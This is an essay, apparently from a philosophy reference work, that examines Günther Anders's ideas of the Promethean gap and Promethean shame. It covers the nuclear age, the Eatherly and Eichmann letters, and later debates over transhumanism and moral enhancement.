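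Dawsey quotes a formula from the series in the new translation, "the human being is bigger and smaller than itself". We are smaller because we can feel much less than we can do, and bigger because what we make will affect great-grandchildren we will never meet. In *Reflections on the H Bomb*, from the same year as the book, Anders wrote that if modern people regard anything as infinite, it is their own power. Goethe's Faust despaired because he could not know everything, but Anders thought people today should worry that they imagine and feel so little compared with what they know.

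### The supraliminal and the inverted utopians

Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal when it is too faint to notice. Anders uses "supraliminal" for the opposite case, something too large. In the essay on the bomb he applies the word to history. The nap he took one afternoon three years earlier happened, but no historian will ever mention it. The sinking of Atlantis, if it happened, is at the other extreme. It was too big to be an event in the history of Atlantis, because it ended that history. A nuclear war would also be supraliminal. Statesmen might prepare for it to reach some historical goal, but once it began there would be no history left in which to reach it.

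Anders argued that nuclear tests were already more than experiments. An experiment is supposed to happen in a sealed space, which is why the testers chose remote coral islands. But the fallout spread through air, sea and rain until the laboratory was as large as the globe. It reached a Japanese fishing boat 130 kilometres from one explosion, and Anders remarked that nobody could claim that Aikichi Kuboyama, a fisherman on board, had died experimentally.

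The word also suits his theory of the faculties, since an effect can be too large for someone's imagination or feelings to register. An effect can also be too far off in time, and Anders writes that we throw further than we can see because we are short-sighted. In 1956 people could think of 1967 as the future, but the year 2500 was too remote to picture, and its inhabitants did not seem like anyone's great-grandchildren. Yet what people did with the bomb could already decide whether anyone would be alive then.

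His most quotable version of the idea is in a later book, *Die atomare Bedrohung* ("The Atomic Threat", 1972), in a passage that Diwiak's *Das Zentrum bin ich* takes as a starting point. Anders calls us "inverted utopians" because utopians can imagine a better world but cannot make it, whereas we cannot imagine what we make. Taken literally, this is too strong, since nobody builds a complicated device without imagining it first, and the bomb's designers could have drawn it in full detail. Anders is more careful in the *Commandments*, where he says that we cannot grasp the effect of what we produce.

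### Two causes, two cures

Anders explains the gap in two ways, which Schraube separates. One explanation is that the human psyche is narrow by nature. The other is that making a product now involves so many workers and countries that hardly any worker can picture the finished thing. In *Appetite for destruction*, van Munster and Sylvest (2019) lean towards the second explanation when they describe the gap as the condition of people who perform specialised tasks without being aware of any larger whole.

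Suppose the bookkeeper from the last section works for a firm that makes valves, and one customer uses them in bombs. She has never seen a bomb. Her imagination has not failed, because nobody has told her where the valves go and she has had no reason to imagine bombs.

Anders thought the problem went deeper than ignorance. He called modern work "medial", meaning that the worker goes along with a firm whose aims are none of his business, neither really acting nor merely submitting. In his account, everyone agrees that working is good, whatever the work is for, and that the product is morally neutral, so conscientiousness replaces conscience. If the bookkeeper found out about the bombs and refused to add the column, her colleagues would think her a fool, and she would soon face consequences. Anders called the workplace the birthplace of the conformist and believed that its training carried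 over into the rest of life. He recognised it in the defendants at the trials for crimes against humanity, who were offended that anyone held them personally responsible.

Anders also thought that people stop taking in whatever they have no say in, summing this up as "What I can't do doesn't concern me". Many Germans, he wrote, probably did know about the installations for mass murder. But they failed to take in what they knew because doing anything about it was out of the question from the start, so they lived on as if they did not know.

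We can separate the two causes by looking at cases where only one is present. A president who has read the war plan, with its list of targets and estimates of the dead, sees the whole product, so divided labour hides nothing from him. Yet Anders says that he grasps it no better than a miner does, and that those who control the bomb are, in the words of the *Commandments*, "fundamentally incompetent". If this is true, natural limits are enough to produce the gap. Divided labour can be tested with a worker who makes one part of a device that will kill one person. By Anders's own numbers, anyone can imagine and feel for one victim. If this worker feels nothing, divided labour is also enough to produce the gap.

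The two explanations call for different remedies. If the psyche is too narrow, telling the bookkeeper about the bombs will not help much. People would have to train their imagination, as Anders demands, or stop making things whose effects they cannot feel. But if the organisation of work is to blame, an ordinary imagination may be enough once the firm tells her what the valves are for and gives her a say in whether to sell them. Anders puts most of his hope in training, perhaps because he saw no way to reorganise work. He writes that we cannot even imagine a style of production different from the present one, which is at odds with his demand that we stretch our imagination.

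### Why nobody was afraid

"But where is our fear?" Anders asks in his essay on the bomb. He could not find even as much as an influenza epidemic would cause. He mocked the period's fashionable name, the "Age of Anxiety", and proposed calling it the age of the inability to fear. He thought anxiety had become a commodity, found in expensive journals and advertisements for sleeping pills. Everyone talked about it, but hardly anyone did so because they felt it.

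Anders names the Promethean gap as the main cause of this apocalypse blindness. Feelings, including fear, have a small capacity, and the end of humanity exceeds it. People can still know the facts, but they use this knowledge as an alibi, calling out "I know, I know!" so that they don't have to know any more. Medial work adds to the blindness. A man who repeats the same step until the siren sounds never works towards a goal of his own, so he loses the habit of looking ahead and has no sense of a future in which an end could appear.

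Anders also gives a historical cause, faith in progress. Believers in progress thought history would improve without end, so anything bad was only not yet better and would soon be over. They could not conceive of a "bad end" because they believed in neither the truly bad nor an end. They even hid their own deaths from themselves, as in the American cemeteries advertised like holiday resorts. Many people have since lost this faith, but Anders says their attitudes have not caught up with their opinions, which is another gap. Christians who expected Judgement and hell had been better prepared for a bad end, and minor events or omens could set off great waves of terror among them.

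This part of the argument does not fit well with the theory of faculties. If earlier generations could fear the end of the world, human beings are capable of that fear, and modern people have lost an ability rather than reached a natural limit. Anders could reply that those Christians feared for their own souls, and that he never denied that people can fear for themselves. But a nuclear war would kill each of us too, so it ought to frighten us for the same reason. History must therefore explain more of our lack of fear than the fixed capacity of the psyche does. This objection does not affect the claim about mourning and remorse, because fearing hell never required anyone to mourn for thousands.

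Anders also mentions a simpler explanation. The bomb appeared just when millions of people could go to bed for the first time in years without fearing the police or an air raid, and they did not want to be afraid again.

People also seem to have been less blind than Anders thought. Costello cites polls from the late 1950s in which most West Germans rejected nuclear arms, and some told interviewers that atomic weapons meant death. Anders could reply that these people knew the danger but did not fear it. But the public fear of those years later receded while the weapons remained, which suggests that people did feel fear but could not sustain it.

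### How shame and the gap are related

Anders says he chose the word "Promethean" for the gap partly to show its close connection with Promethean shame. In both, people fail to measure up to what they have made. But shame is a feeling about oneself, while the gap is mostly an absence of feeling about consequences. The two are most alike in the gap between device and body, where the shortcoming is easy to notice. T. could see his hands next to the machine, but nobody can see their own failure to mourn in that way.

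Promethean shame and the Promethean gap can each occur without the other. The bookkeeper may feel ashamed in front of the computing machine even though she can picture the effect of its work perfectly well, a column of figures with the right total. She may also feel nothing about the valves while being proud of her firm and all its equipment, which is the gap without shame. Evidence that people feel small beside machines would therefore not show that they are numb to what the machines do, or vice versa.

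Promethean shame may still help to keep the gap open. Someone who has gone over to the machine's side, as Anders says T. did, has little reason to regret that he cannot mourn, because machines do not mourn either. Anders also describes a few people in whom a different shame worked against the gap. They had begun to be afraid as they read the news about the bomb, then put the newspaper down and slipped back into worrying about tomorrow and the day after, and they were ashamed of that. This was not Promethean shame, because they measured themselves against the danger rather than against a machine, but they had at least noticed how little they felt.

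## Guilt, responsibility and Anders's remedies

In the spring of 1959 Anders read in an American news magazine about Claude Eatherly, who apparently could not return to ordinary worries about tomorrow. Eatherly had commanded the *Straight Flush*, the aircraft that checked the weather over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and gave the bomber the go-ahead. He was now a patient in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas, after two suicide attempts and a string of odd crimes. Anders wrote to him on 3 June, and *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962) contains the correspondence that followed. In it Anders gives his fullest account of how the Promethean gap affects guilt. If people can help to do things too large to foresee or repent, it is unclear whether anyone is still responsible for them.

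### The Hiroshima pilot

Robert Jungk, the journalist who wrote the book's foreword, describes how Eatherly tried to live normally and failed. Eatherly left the air force in 1947, rose to sales manager at an oil company in Houston, and stuffed banknotes into envelopes addressed to Hiroshima. In 1950 he took an overdose of sleeping pills in New Orleans. In 1953 a court sentenced him to nine months for forging a small cheque. Later he held up cashiers and left without the money. The doctors at Waco spoke of a "guilt complex" and gave him insulin injections several times a week for six months.

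Anders told Eatherly that the doctors were wrong, and called him "guiltlessly guilty". Eatherly was guiltless because the air force had used him like a screw in a machine and he had not known what his flight would lead to. He was guilty because he had still helped bring it about. Anders refused to console him, since people who console always say that it was not so bad. It is hard enough to come to terms with having harmed one person, and nobody can repent 200,000 deaths. Eatherly's repentance was therefore bound to fail, and Anders thought that his panic at failing was almost a proof of moral health. In Anders's view, Eatherly still had to keep trying, because only the daily experience of this failure could stop people from taking part in such a thing again.

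Anders explained Eatherly's crimes in the same way. The public celebrated Eatherly for what he felt guilty about, so he turned to acts that everyone recognises as crimes. In an open letter to President Kennedy in 1961, Anders cited Hegel's idea that a wrongdoer has a right to punishment, and argued that Eatherly had been trying to claim that right. He wrote that doctors who studied Eatherly's behaviour without mentioning Hiroshima were like people who watch someone club a man to death and note only how unusually loud the screams are.

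### How much depends on his story

The American journalist William Bradford Huie disputed this picture in *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964). He argued that the guilt-stricken pilot was largely a legend that reporters and peace campaigners had built up, and that Eatherly's crimes and breakdowns had other causes.

*Burning Conscience* itself contains some support for Huie. Jungk mentions that Eatherly had a nervous breakdown in 1943, two years before Hiroshima, after thirteen months of continuous patrols over the South Pacific. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* reports that Paul Tibbets, who flew the bomber, also said Eatherly's mental troubles went back to the war, though Tibbets was defending the mission and had reason to say so. Anders had worked out Eatherly's motives before the two men met. He had also guessed at a hidden feeling in T. at the exhibition, apparently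 without ever asking about it, but he did ask Eatherly, who agreed with him. Eatherly's agreement is weak evidence, however, because he was a lonely patient whom a philosopher had just called indispensable to mankind.

Jungk also tells of a rumour that one of the Hiroshima pilots had entered a monastery to pray for forgiveness. It closely resembles the bomber pilot story that Anders used in 1956. Jungk says the rumour was a myth and the man had become director of a chocolate factory. But he adds that it was "more true than reality", because the invented act of repentance was one that somebody had to perform sooner or later. Readers who remember Huie's doubts will find this alarming.

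Part of Anders's argument would hold even if Huie was right about everything. A crew that helps to destroy a city without knowing what weapon is coming is in a strange moral position, even if its members are untroubled afterwards. *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* points out that Eatherly himself saw the flight at the time as just another job, as Anders's theory would predict. But Anders's diagnosis of Eatherly would be wrong, because a breakdown can't be a sane response to Hiroshima if Hiroshima did not cause it.

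Anders's hopes would suffer most. He told Eatherly that he had "proven" that a man can function as part of a machine and still keep his conscience, and that without him people would have "no right and no reason to hope". That is a lot to rest on one man, and there were probably better examples, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, who objected before the bombs were dropped, when an objection could still have made a difference. Traverso recalls in *Auschwitz and Hiroshima* that Szilard proposed giving up the atom bomb once it was clear that Germany could not build one before the war ended, and that he opposed dropping it on Japanese cities.

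### Why Eichmann cannot plead the gap

Adolf Eichmann organised the transport of Jews to the extermination camps. Garcia (2024), in *Nós, os filhos de Eichmann*, dates Eichmann's responsibility for the mass transports from the Wannsee conference of 1942, in which he took part. At his trial in Israel in 1961, he called himself a little cog in the machinery, and his lawyer compared him with the man who released the bomb over Hiroshima. This was awkward for Anders, because his theory seemed to help the defence. If a pilot could be a guiltless part of a machine, Eichmann might say that he was one too.

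Anders had already stated the rule that makes this defence tempting: "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." It appeared in "Commandments in the Atomic Age", a 1957 newspaper article that, according to Aphelis, his wife Charlotte Zelka translated so that he could send it to Eatherly. A man who means to kill his neighbour can picture the neighbour's face, which may stop him, but a man who signs an order that will kill a hundred thousand people has no such picture. Anders later wrote that outsized things do not even leave us cold, since coldness would still be a feeling, and that we are becoming "emotional illiterates".

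In 1964 Anders addressed an open letter, *We Sons of Eichmann*, to Eichmann's eldest son, Klaus. He warned that our moral powers may not keep up with our machines and that anyone could become an Eichmann, but he did not conclude that Eichmann was innocent. Suppose an official receives a plan to deport a million people, tries to imagine them, and finds that he cannot. On Anders's account, this failure is a warning that the act is too big for him to answer for, and it comes while he can still refuse. If he goes on, he does so despite the warning. An official who never tried to imagine the million people can't offer as an excuse that they were unimaginable.

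Anders had made a similar point in his first letter to Eatherly, where he wrote that the experience of failing to repent might keep people from doing such things again. In his letter to Klaus Eichmann, he places the failure before the deed, when it can save someone.

Anders also denied that the gap described Eichmann's position, though specialised work had left millions of other workers unable to picture the final result. Eichmann had sat in conferences where the organisers weighed up methods of killing over cognac. He had watched some of the killing and felt sick, and he even asked the court to take note of his nausea. On Anders's theory, the nausea counts against him, because it was a warning that needed no imagination and he carried on for years after it.

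Traverso disputes Anders's view that industrial killing no longer needed hatred. He argues that hatred of Jews was a necessary condition of the genocide, and that historians have since shown how much of the violence was passionate and fanatical. The warning may therefore stop a conscientious official who would be horrified by the result, but it won't stop someone who wants that result.

Anders ended his letter to Klaus Eichmann by asking him to join the movement against nuclear weapons. He got no answer, and he wrote again in 1988, when he was in his eighties.

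### Too lenient or too harsh

Anders says in the "Commandments" that the people who control the bomb are incompetent to judge it and that this is "certainly not their fault". Traverso sees that such remarks could lead to the conclusion that, if technology has replaced human beings as the subject of history, nobody chose Auschwitz or Hiroshima and it makes no sense to speak of guilt. He thinks Anders avoided this conclusion in the letters to Eatherly, but that Anders's philosophy always left it open. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* is more confident, and holds that Anders never lets the human being "off the hook".

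In the "Commandments", Anders writes that we know our actions already affect the health of generations not yet born, and that it is "criminal negligence" to go on as if we did not know. So a person can be to blame for harm he cannot feel, as long as he knows about it. This explains Anders's contempt for Harry Truman, who was asked on his 75th birthday what he regretted and said that he should have married earlier. Anders blamed Truman for not trying to repent Hiroshima, even though by Anders's own account no one could repent so many deaths.

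The bookkeeper whose firm makes valves for bombs is a harder case, because she does not know about the bombs and so gets no warning. Anders would say she should ask. He wrote to Kennedy that nobody merely "co-acts", and that we must use our conscience to decide how far we may take part in things as well as how we should act on our own. That seems right for someone who has grounds for suspicion. But anyone who works, shops and pays taxes takes part in thousands of things, and no one can trace what all of them lead to.

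Anders's doctrine can seem too harsh, especially towards Eatherly, whom he calls guilty despite repeatedly saying that Eatherly did not know what he was doing. Suppose a pharmacist hands over a bottle that the factory has labelled wrongly, and the customer dies. She has done nothing wrong, but we would think less of her if she shrugged and said that labels were not her job. We expect her to be shaken, perhaps to write to the family, and to check bottles differently from then on. Anders wanted roughly the same from Eatherly. He did not want anyone to punish Eatherly, and reported that none of the survivors he had met in Hiroshima did either. He wanted Eatherly to go on living "as the one who has done it". "Guilt" is a confusing word for this because it suggests blame, and "responsibility" would probably have been better.

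Anders also readily saw Eichmann's excuse in many other people. He told Eatherly that the workers who built Polaris rockets and the scientists who tested chemical weapons used the same arguments. Yet when Eichmann's lawyer compared his client with the Hiroshima crew, Anders found the analogy appalling. The airmen, he wrote, had carried out two missions that they were bound to see as acts of war, while Eichmann had spent years exterminating people whose deaths had no bearing on the war. Any court would distinguish the two on these grounds, without reference to the Promethean gap. The theory can explain how decent people come to do terrible things, but Anders judges each person's guilt by what they knew and intended.

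### What Anders told people to do

Anders wrote the "Commandments" as thoughts to have on waking, and the first is the single word "Atom". The main task he sets is to widen the moral imagination, which the English version calls "moral fantasy". He wants people to stretch their imagination, and their even narrower feelings, "violently", until they can take in what they are doing and then accept or reject it. They should also stretch their sense of time until the distant future seems like a neighbouring district. Political Theology Network notes that Anders had in mind something like the spiritual exercises of Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits. Ignatius gave precise instructions, such as imagining hell with each of the five senses in turn. The "Commandments" describe no exercise in such detail, which is a serious gap in a programme of training.

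Anders is more definite about fear, telling his readers to have the courage to be afraid and to produce as much fear as the danger deserves. The Brooklyn Rail quotes a later version in which he adds that they should frighten their neighbours as themselves. He thought the habit of leaving things to experts stood in the way. Because work is divided into fields, people assume that the bomb is a matter for politicians and generals. They start by thinking that they are not allowed to interfere and soon conclude that they do not need to. Anders replied that nobody is an expert on the end of the world, so everybody has the same right to speak about it. He saw the same habit in the Texas jury that committed Eatherly to the hospital in January 1961. According to an observer who wrote to Anders, Eatherly did not seem to the jurors like the madman the doctors described, but they decided that the doctors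 must know.

#### The maxims of things

Kant held that people should act only on maxims, or personal rules, that they could want everyone to follow. Anders applied this test to equipment, telling readers in the "Commandments" to own and use a thing only if they could adopt its built-in maxims as their own. He reasoned that we now treat one another through instruments, and so in whatever way the instruments allow. He thought a senior official in a nuclear programme could search his own heart and find nothing especially wicked, yet find in his weapons a worldwide version of the wish of Herostratus, who burned down the temple at Ephesus to become famous.

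Anders's test is a good way of catching people whose private conscience is clear, but it is hard to apply to most things. A kitchen knife has no single maxim, and the bookkeeper's valves would work equally well in a milking machine. The test gives a plain answer for the hydrogen bomb, which Anders did not consider a tool because its effects would destroy any purpose someone might use it for.

#### Refusing to make things

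Eatherly asked Anders whether the nuclear scientists could be persuaded to stop work, since he thought armies and governments would be helpless without them. Anders was encouraged by those who had spoken out, including the eighteen German physicists who had publicly opposed nuclear arms, but he did not want to rely on scientists, most of whom have average morals like everyone else. He later called for a "product strike", in which workers refuse to make a particular product. According to The Brooklyn Rail, his precedent was the German workers who refused to produce armaments in 1917 and 1918.

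In his reply to Eatherly, Anders also makes a more modest proposal. He argues that most people who would like to kill an annoying neighbour refrain mainly because they fear breaking a taboo, not because they love humanity. He therefore wanted public opinion to become so hostile to nuclear weapons that even people "without imagination" would behave as if they had moral reasons. He did not expect this work to end, because even if every bomb were gone, people would still know how to build one, and each generation would have to refuse again to do so.

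In the late 1980s Anders lost patience with peaceful protest. He argued that demonstrations had become mere performances, and that people threatened with death by nuclear technology could use violence in self-defence against those responsible. Many of his old allies in the peace movement were dismayed, and objected that he was permitting individuals to kill on their own judgement.

### Whether the imagination can stretch

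Anders tells people to stretch faculties that he has described as almost rigid. In the "Commandments" he calls the limit an "allegedly unbreakable frontier", and says he states it only to shock people into breaking through it. Two years later he told Eatherly that nobody could repent 200,000 deaths. Some stretching may be possible, as his later remarks about pictures from Vietnam suggest, but it would not get far. Someone who had learned to mourn ten people instead of one would still be unable to mourn a hundred thousand.

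The idea of the warning offers a solution because it only requires people to try. A swimmer who dives and can't touch the bottom still learns that the water is deep. If the exercises work this way, they can fail every time and still be worth doing, and Anders wrote that "repeated frustration does not refute the need for repeating the effort". But he never quite says that this is all he expects of them, and his talk of catching up with ourselves suggests he expects much more.

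Even this weaker version has a flaw, because nobody can picture ten million children saved by a vaccination campaign any more than ten million dead. An official who stopped whenever his imagination failed would stop the vaccinations too. He can learn from the warning that an act is very large, but he has to find out by ordinary means whether it is good or bad. That is not difficult for a weapon or a deportation, but it may be the whole problem for a new technology with mixed effects.

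People can observe the taboo that Anders described to Eatherly without stretching their imagination, just as most people never commit murder even though they have never tried to picture one in detail. But to establish the taboo, someone must first see that a new device belongs among the forbidden things, while everyone else still thinks of it as a bigger version of an old one. For that, Anders still needed a few people with more imagination than usual.

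## Should human limits be accepted or overcome?

People who can make more than they can take responsibility for might limit what they make or try to change themselves. Anders wanted some of both, but later philosophers have mostly favored one or the other. Hannah Arendt and Jean-Pierre Dupuy distrust the wish to escape conditions nobody chose, such as birth and death, and Dupuy thinks Promethean shame motivates this wish. Ray Brassier, Nick Bostrom, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu reply that people have no obligation to stay as they are.

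### Arendt on the given and the made

Arendt began *The Human Condition* (1958) with Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union had launched in October 1957. She was struck by a newspaper report that expressed relief at this first step towards escape from people's "imprisonment to the earth". Christians had called the earth a vale of tears and philosophers had called the body a prison of the soul, but she thought nobody had ever seen the earth as a prison for the body. She saw the same wish to escape in scientists who were trying to make life artificial and who promised a new kind of human being within a hundred years. She wrote that this future man rebels against existence as it was given to him, "a free gift from nowhere (secularly speaking)", and wants to exchange it for something he has made himself.

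T., Anders's companion at the exhibition, similarly minded having been born rather than made. But Arendt describes a rebellion, and people can rebel while thinking highly of themselves. She does not claim that the scientists were ashamed.

Arendt's other worry is closer to the Promethean gap. Scientists could prove their truths with formulas and working devices, but people might no longer be able to express those truths in ordinary speech and thought. They would then need machines to think and speak for them. If know-how and thought became permanently separated, she wrote in a passage that Aphelis quotes, people would become slaves "not so much of our machines as of our know-how". Arendt wanted people to think about what they were doing and to treat the remaking of human life as a political question, which scientists could not settle for everyone else. Her demand is easier to meet than Anders's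 because a citizen could do all this without mourning anybody, but that citizen might discuss a bombing raid intelligently and still feel nothing about it.

Arendt wrote about the human condition rather than defending a fixed human nature. She thought that if we have a nature, only a god could know and define it. The human condition includes birth, death and life on earth, as well as everything people build, because what they build shapes them as much as natural things do. She therefore could not object that a designed human being would violate human nature, only that it would live under different conditions, and somebody would still have to show that those conditions were worse.

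### Dupuy on the shame of being born

Dupuy, a French philosopher, tried to show it in "Some Pitfalls in the Philosophical Foundations of Nanoethics" (2007). His main target was a 2002 report by the US National Science Foundation, which predicted that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would converge and transform civilisation. One of its scenarios included the words "No death". Dupuy treated the programme as a dream and its wording as a set of symptoms, without asking whether any of it was feasible, because he thought such dreams change the human condition even if engineers never realise them.

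Dupuy finds behind this dream a revolt against death and a subtler one against birth, which he calls Promethean shame, borrowing Anders's term. He explains the shame through Jean-Paul Sartre, who acknowledged a debt to Anders. In Sartre's philosophy, people can choose anything except whether to be free, and it sickens them to discover that they are not the foundation of their own being. Someone who feels this tries to become his own maker, so that he owes his freedom to nobody. Dupuy argues that anyone who succeeded would no longer be free, because a free person always finds something in himself that he did not choose and has to take up or struggle against, and a wholly self-made being would find nothing like that.

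Dupuy has another argument that does not depend on Sartre. Before a person can redesign himself, he has to regard himself as a mechanism that could take any shape. But his wishes then belong to the mechanism too, so it becomes unclear on whose behalf he should prefer one shape to another. Dupuy adds that human responsibilities are growing without limit while the moral resources for meeting them shrink at the same pace. His theory is gloomier than Anders's because Dupuy thinks the sciences of the mind also erode the standards by which people could judge what they produce.

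Dupuy has also applied Arendt and Anders to the atom bomb. He contrasts technologies of death with technologies of life, and says the most remarkable feature of our time is that the difference "makes no difference". Presumably he means that the makers of both start something whose effects they cannot grasp, not that a bomb and a gene therapy do equal harm.

The 2007 essay ends with a Talmudic tale about the prophet Jeremiah, who comes to understand creation so well that he makes a golem, an artificial man. The golem asks Jeremiah whether he realises what confusion he has caused, since nobody who meets a stranger in the street will ever again know whether God or Jeremiah made him. Jeremiah, who had not thought of this, asks the golem what to do and, on its advice, unmakes it. He concludes that people should learn how to create a human being but refrain from doing so. In Anders's terms, he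 breaks the rule that people must do whatever they can do.

### Transhumanism as shame in practice

Transhumanists want to use technology to lengthen human life and extend human abilities, perhaps until our descendants count as "posthuman". The philosopher Babette Babich reads this movement as an expression of Promethean shame. She argues that people want to be products, perhaps with serial numbers, so that they can upgrade themselves and replace whatever wears out. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who she points out also sells technology, looks forward to a merger of people and digital machines. Babich regards his vision as a cheerful version of what Anders had described darkly in 1956.

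*Promethean Shame in the Age of Rationalist Cults* (2025), by Triple Ampersand, discusses a more recent example, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who is trying to delay death with gene therapy, plasma transfusions and up to a hundred supplements a day. He walked out of an interview in Mumbai because of the air pollution, wearing a mask and a T-shirt with the words "Don't Die". The essay concludes that Promethean shame persists. But the T-shirt suggests more simply that Johnson is afraid of dying, and people drank elixirs to prolong their lives long before they had machines to envy. To count as Promethean shame, his fear would have to include some resentment that products can outlast him. His habit of measuring every part of his life is only weak evidence of that resentment, since people with diabetes also keep careful records.

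Kurzweil fits this reading even less well. He calls death a calamity and a problem to overcome, but he also writes that the essence of the human species is "to extend and expand our boundaries". This is pride in the species, and Anders thought only an invented clown would talk that way. A defender of Anders could say Kurzweil is hiding his shame under bravado, but to show this, the defender would need an earlier admission of distress from Kurzweil, like Marinetti's.

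Babich also repeats a memory that Anders recorded late in life. At fifteen, on his way home from France at the end of the First World War, he saw a line of soldiers on a station platform, possibly in Liège. They had lost their legs and were leaning against a wall on their stumps, waiting for the train. Babich calls these men transhumans, because nobody will ever need to tell them that their wheelchairs and artificial limbs are extensions of themselves. But a man who has lost his legs wants new ones so that he can walk, not because he is ashamed of having been born. If an engineer offered him legs that were better than the old ones, he might well accept. Babich and Dupuy would have to explain why the same wish is a symptom of shame in someone who has not been injured.

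### Brassier's reply to Dupuy

Brassier answers Dupuy in "Prometheanism and Its Critics" (2014), published in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#*. Brassier uses "Prometheanism" to mean the view that we have no reason to assume a predetermined limit to what people can achieve or how far they can transform themselves. He attacks Dupuy's conclusion, drawn from Arendt, that people should respect a "fragile equilibrium" between what they make and what they are given. He does not discuss Promethean shame.

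Brassier asks how anyone would recognise this equilibrium. Dupuy relies on Ivan Illich, a critic of modern medicine, who held that health care should keep within reasonable limits because we will never eliminate pain, cure every disorder or escape death. Brassier replies that doctors have greatly reduced suffering that was once just as unavoidable. In 1800, accepting the given meant accepting surgery without an anaesthetic. Neither Illich nor Dupuy specifies how much suffering, or which kinds, people should accept today.

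Dupuy also feared that people cannot make sense of death if they only want to get rid of it. Brassier grants that people have learnt to find meaning in illness and death, but denies that they need either to have meaningful lives. A widow may become wiser through grief, but nobody would call that a reason for her husband to have died.

Brassier observes that the golem tale gives no reason why upsetting the order of things is wrong, only the assumption that somebody arranged this order and that we have to defer to it. In his view the world is "simply there, uncreated, without reason or purpose", so any disorder that people add is no worse in itself than the disorder already there. This refutes the idea that the existing order has authority over us, but it is no argument against caution. A gardener who does not believe that God designed her pond may still regret adding a fish that ate everything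 else in it. But Dupuy can't easily fall back on caution alone, because he insists that ethics is more than prudence about risks.

Brassier also answers Dupuy's worry that people who see themselves as mechanisms will lose their standards. He describes reason as the ability to make rules and be bound by them. These rules arise within nature and change over history, and people need no special essence to follow them. Similarly, chess players who know that the pieces are only wood still object when an opponent cheats.

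Brassier's argument is weakest on the Promethean gap. He says that the often disturbing results of our inventions are no objection to the urge to foresee and control. Anders would reply that poor foresight is only part of the problem, and that people who remade the world on a rational plan could be as numb to the results as his physicist is to the blast. O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, raises a related objection on behalf of art. He argues that Brassier leaves out feeling and desire, and that a project for making new human beings would have to work on these as well. He also borrows the Buddhist idea that people suffer because they want permanence when nothing is permanent. If he is right, someone distressed at existing in only one copy could try to lose the wish to last, and would need neither spare bodies nor a reverence for death.

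### Wanting a better body

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) offers a transhumanist reply to the charge of shame, though Bostrom was answering other critics and does not mention Anders. He argues that nature's gifts are "sometimes poisoned" and that we are right to refuse such gifts as cancer, malaria, dementia and our readiness to murder and torture. With our writing, hospitals and long lives, we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, but we have not lost our dignity. For Bostrom, dignity lies in what we are and could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin".

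T. was ashamed of having been born rather than manufactured. If Bostrom is right, that shame rested on a mistake, as Anders also thought, because neither origin confers honor or disgrace. A person can then want a better memory or another fifty years of life without despising what she is now, just as an adult can learn to read without despising the person he was before.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, one of Bostrom's opponents, feared that people might feel less free, and less equal to others, if they knew that someone had programmed their genes. Anders, by contrast, thought people suffered from not having been made. Bostrom replies to Habermas that a person whose parents chose her genes has as much choice about her life as one whose genes came about by chance. He recalls that in the 1970s critics predicted severe psychological damage to children who learnt they had been conceived in a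 test tube, and that the prediction proved entirely false. People may care less about their origins than philosophers expect, which would count against Anders as well as Habermas.

Bostrom has less to say about where people's wishes come from. He wants individuals to decide which technologies to use on themselves, and he sees governments, which have run coercive eugenics programmes, as the main danger. Suppose a drug let the bookkeeper add figures almost as fast as the computing machine. If she takes it because she loves arithmetic, Bostrom's defence is enough. But if her colleagues have started taking it and the office now works at the machine's pace, she is in much the same position as the pilot in the centrifuge, even though no government has forced her to take it. Anders objected to human engineering because equipment set the standard that people had to meet, and a formal right to refuse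 would not change that. Bostrom would probably answer, as he does about inequality, that a social problem calls for a social remedy. That may be right, but she will not be free to choose until somebody has found the remedy.

### Persson and Savulescu on moral enhancement

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu accept something very like the Promethean gap and propose to close it by changing people. They argue that technology lets us act across the whole world and far into the future, but our moral psychology "lags behind". They explain the lag by evolution, writing in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that for most of their history humans lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. People therefore care most about those near them and about the near future. Around the middle of the last century a few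 states became able to destroy the world, and Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century perhaps millions of people will be able to destroy life on Earth.

Anders would have recognised the short-sightedness, but he was less concerned with another of their worries, the few people in any large population who want to do harm. A terrorist who has pictured his victims and looks forward to their deaths does not suffer from the Promethean gap. Climate change is closer to what Anders had in mind, because it is caused by millions of people who mean no harm.

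Persson and Savulescu doubt that education and social reform can improve people quickly enough to avert disaster. They want research into drugs, brain stimulation and genetic modification that would strengthen moral motives. *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* describes such treatments as one part of an approach that also includes cultural and social measures, not as a "magic bullet".

Andersson (2014) states his objection in the title of *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable*. People who refuse to fly less for the sake of strangers in the year 2100 would have to take a morally enhancing drug for the sake of those same strangers. This objection is serious but perhaps not fatal. A society might commit itself to enhancement while its members are willing, as a drinker who does not trust himself can pour away the whisky while he is sober. But that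 willingness would have to last through years of research and trials.

John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, objects that moral enhancement must largely consist of making people think better. Anders would doubt this, because he thought people who knew all about the bomb still failed to fear it.

Stronger feelings do not guarantee better conduct either. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, such stimulation is likely to enhance only particular capacities, "and not always in the desired direction". A person with more empathy may treat her own group better and retaliate more harshly against outsiders. This is equally a problem for Anders, who told people to stretch their feelings, because someone who fully felt the deaths of ten compatriots might demand a bomb rather than refuse to build one.

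Moral enhancement differs from human engineering, although both alter people because they cannot keep up with their equipment. The centrifuge trained a pilot to endure his aircraft, whereas a successful moral treatment would make it harder for him to fly the mission. Anders could not object that it made people smaller for the sake of machines. It would use a pill to seek the same result as his exercises of imagination.

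Anders might still have preferred the exercises, because failing at them serves as a warning. If a drug enabled an official to weep for a thousand deportees, he would still be almost as far from being able to weep for a million, but he might mistake his tears for understanding.

### Where Anders stands

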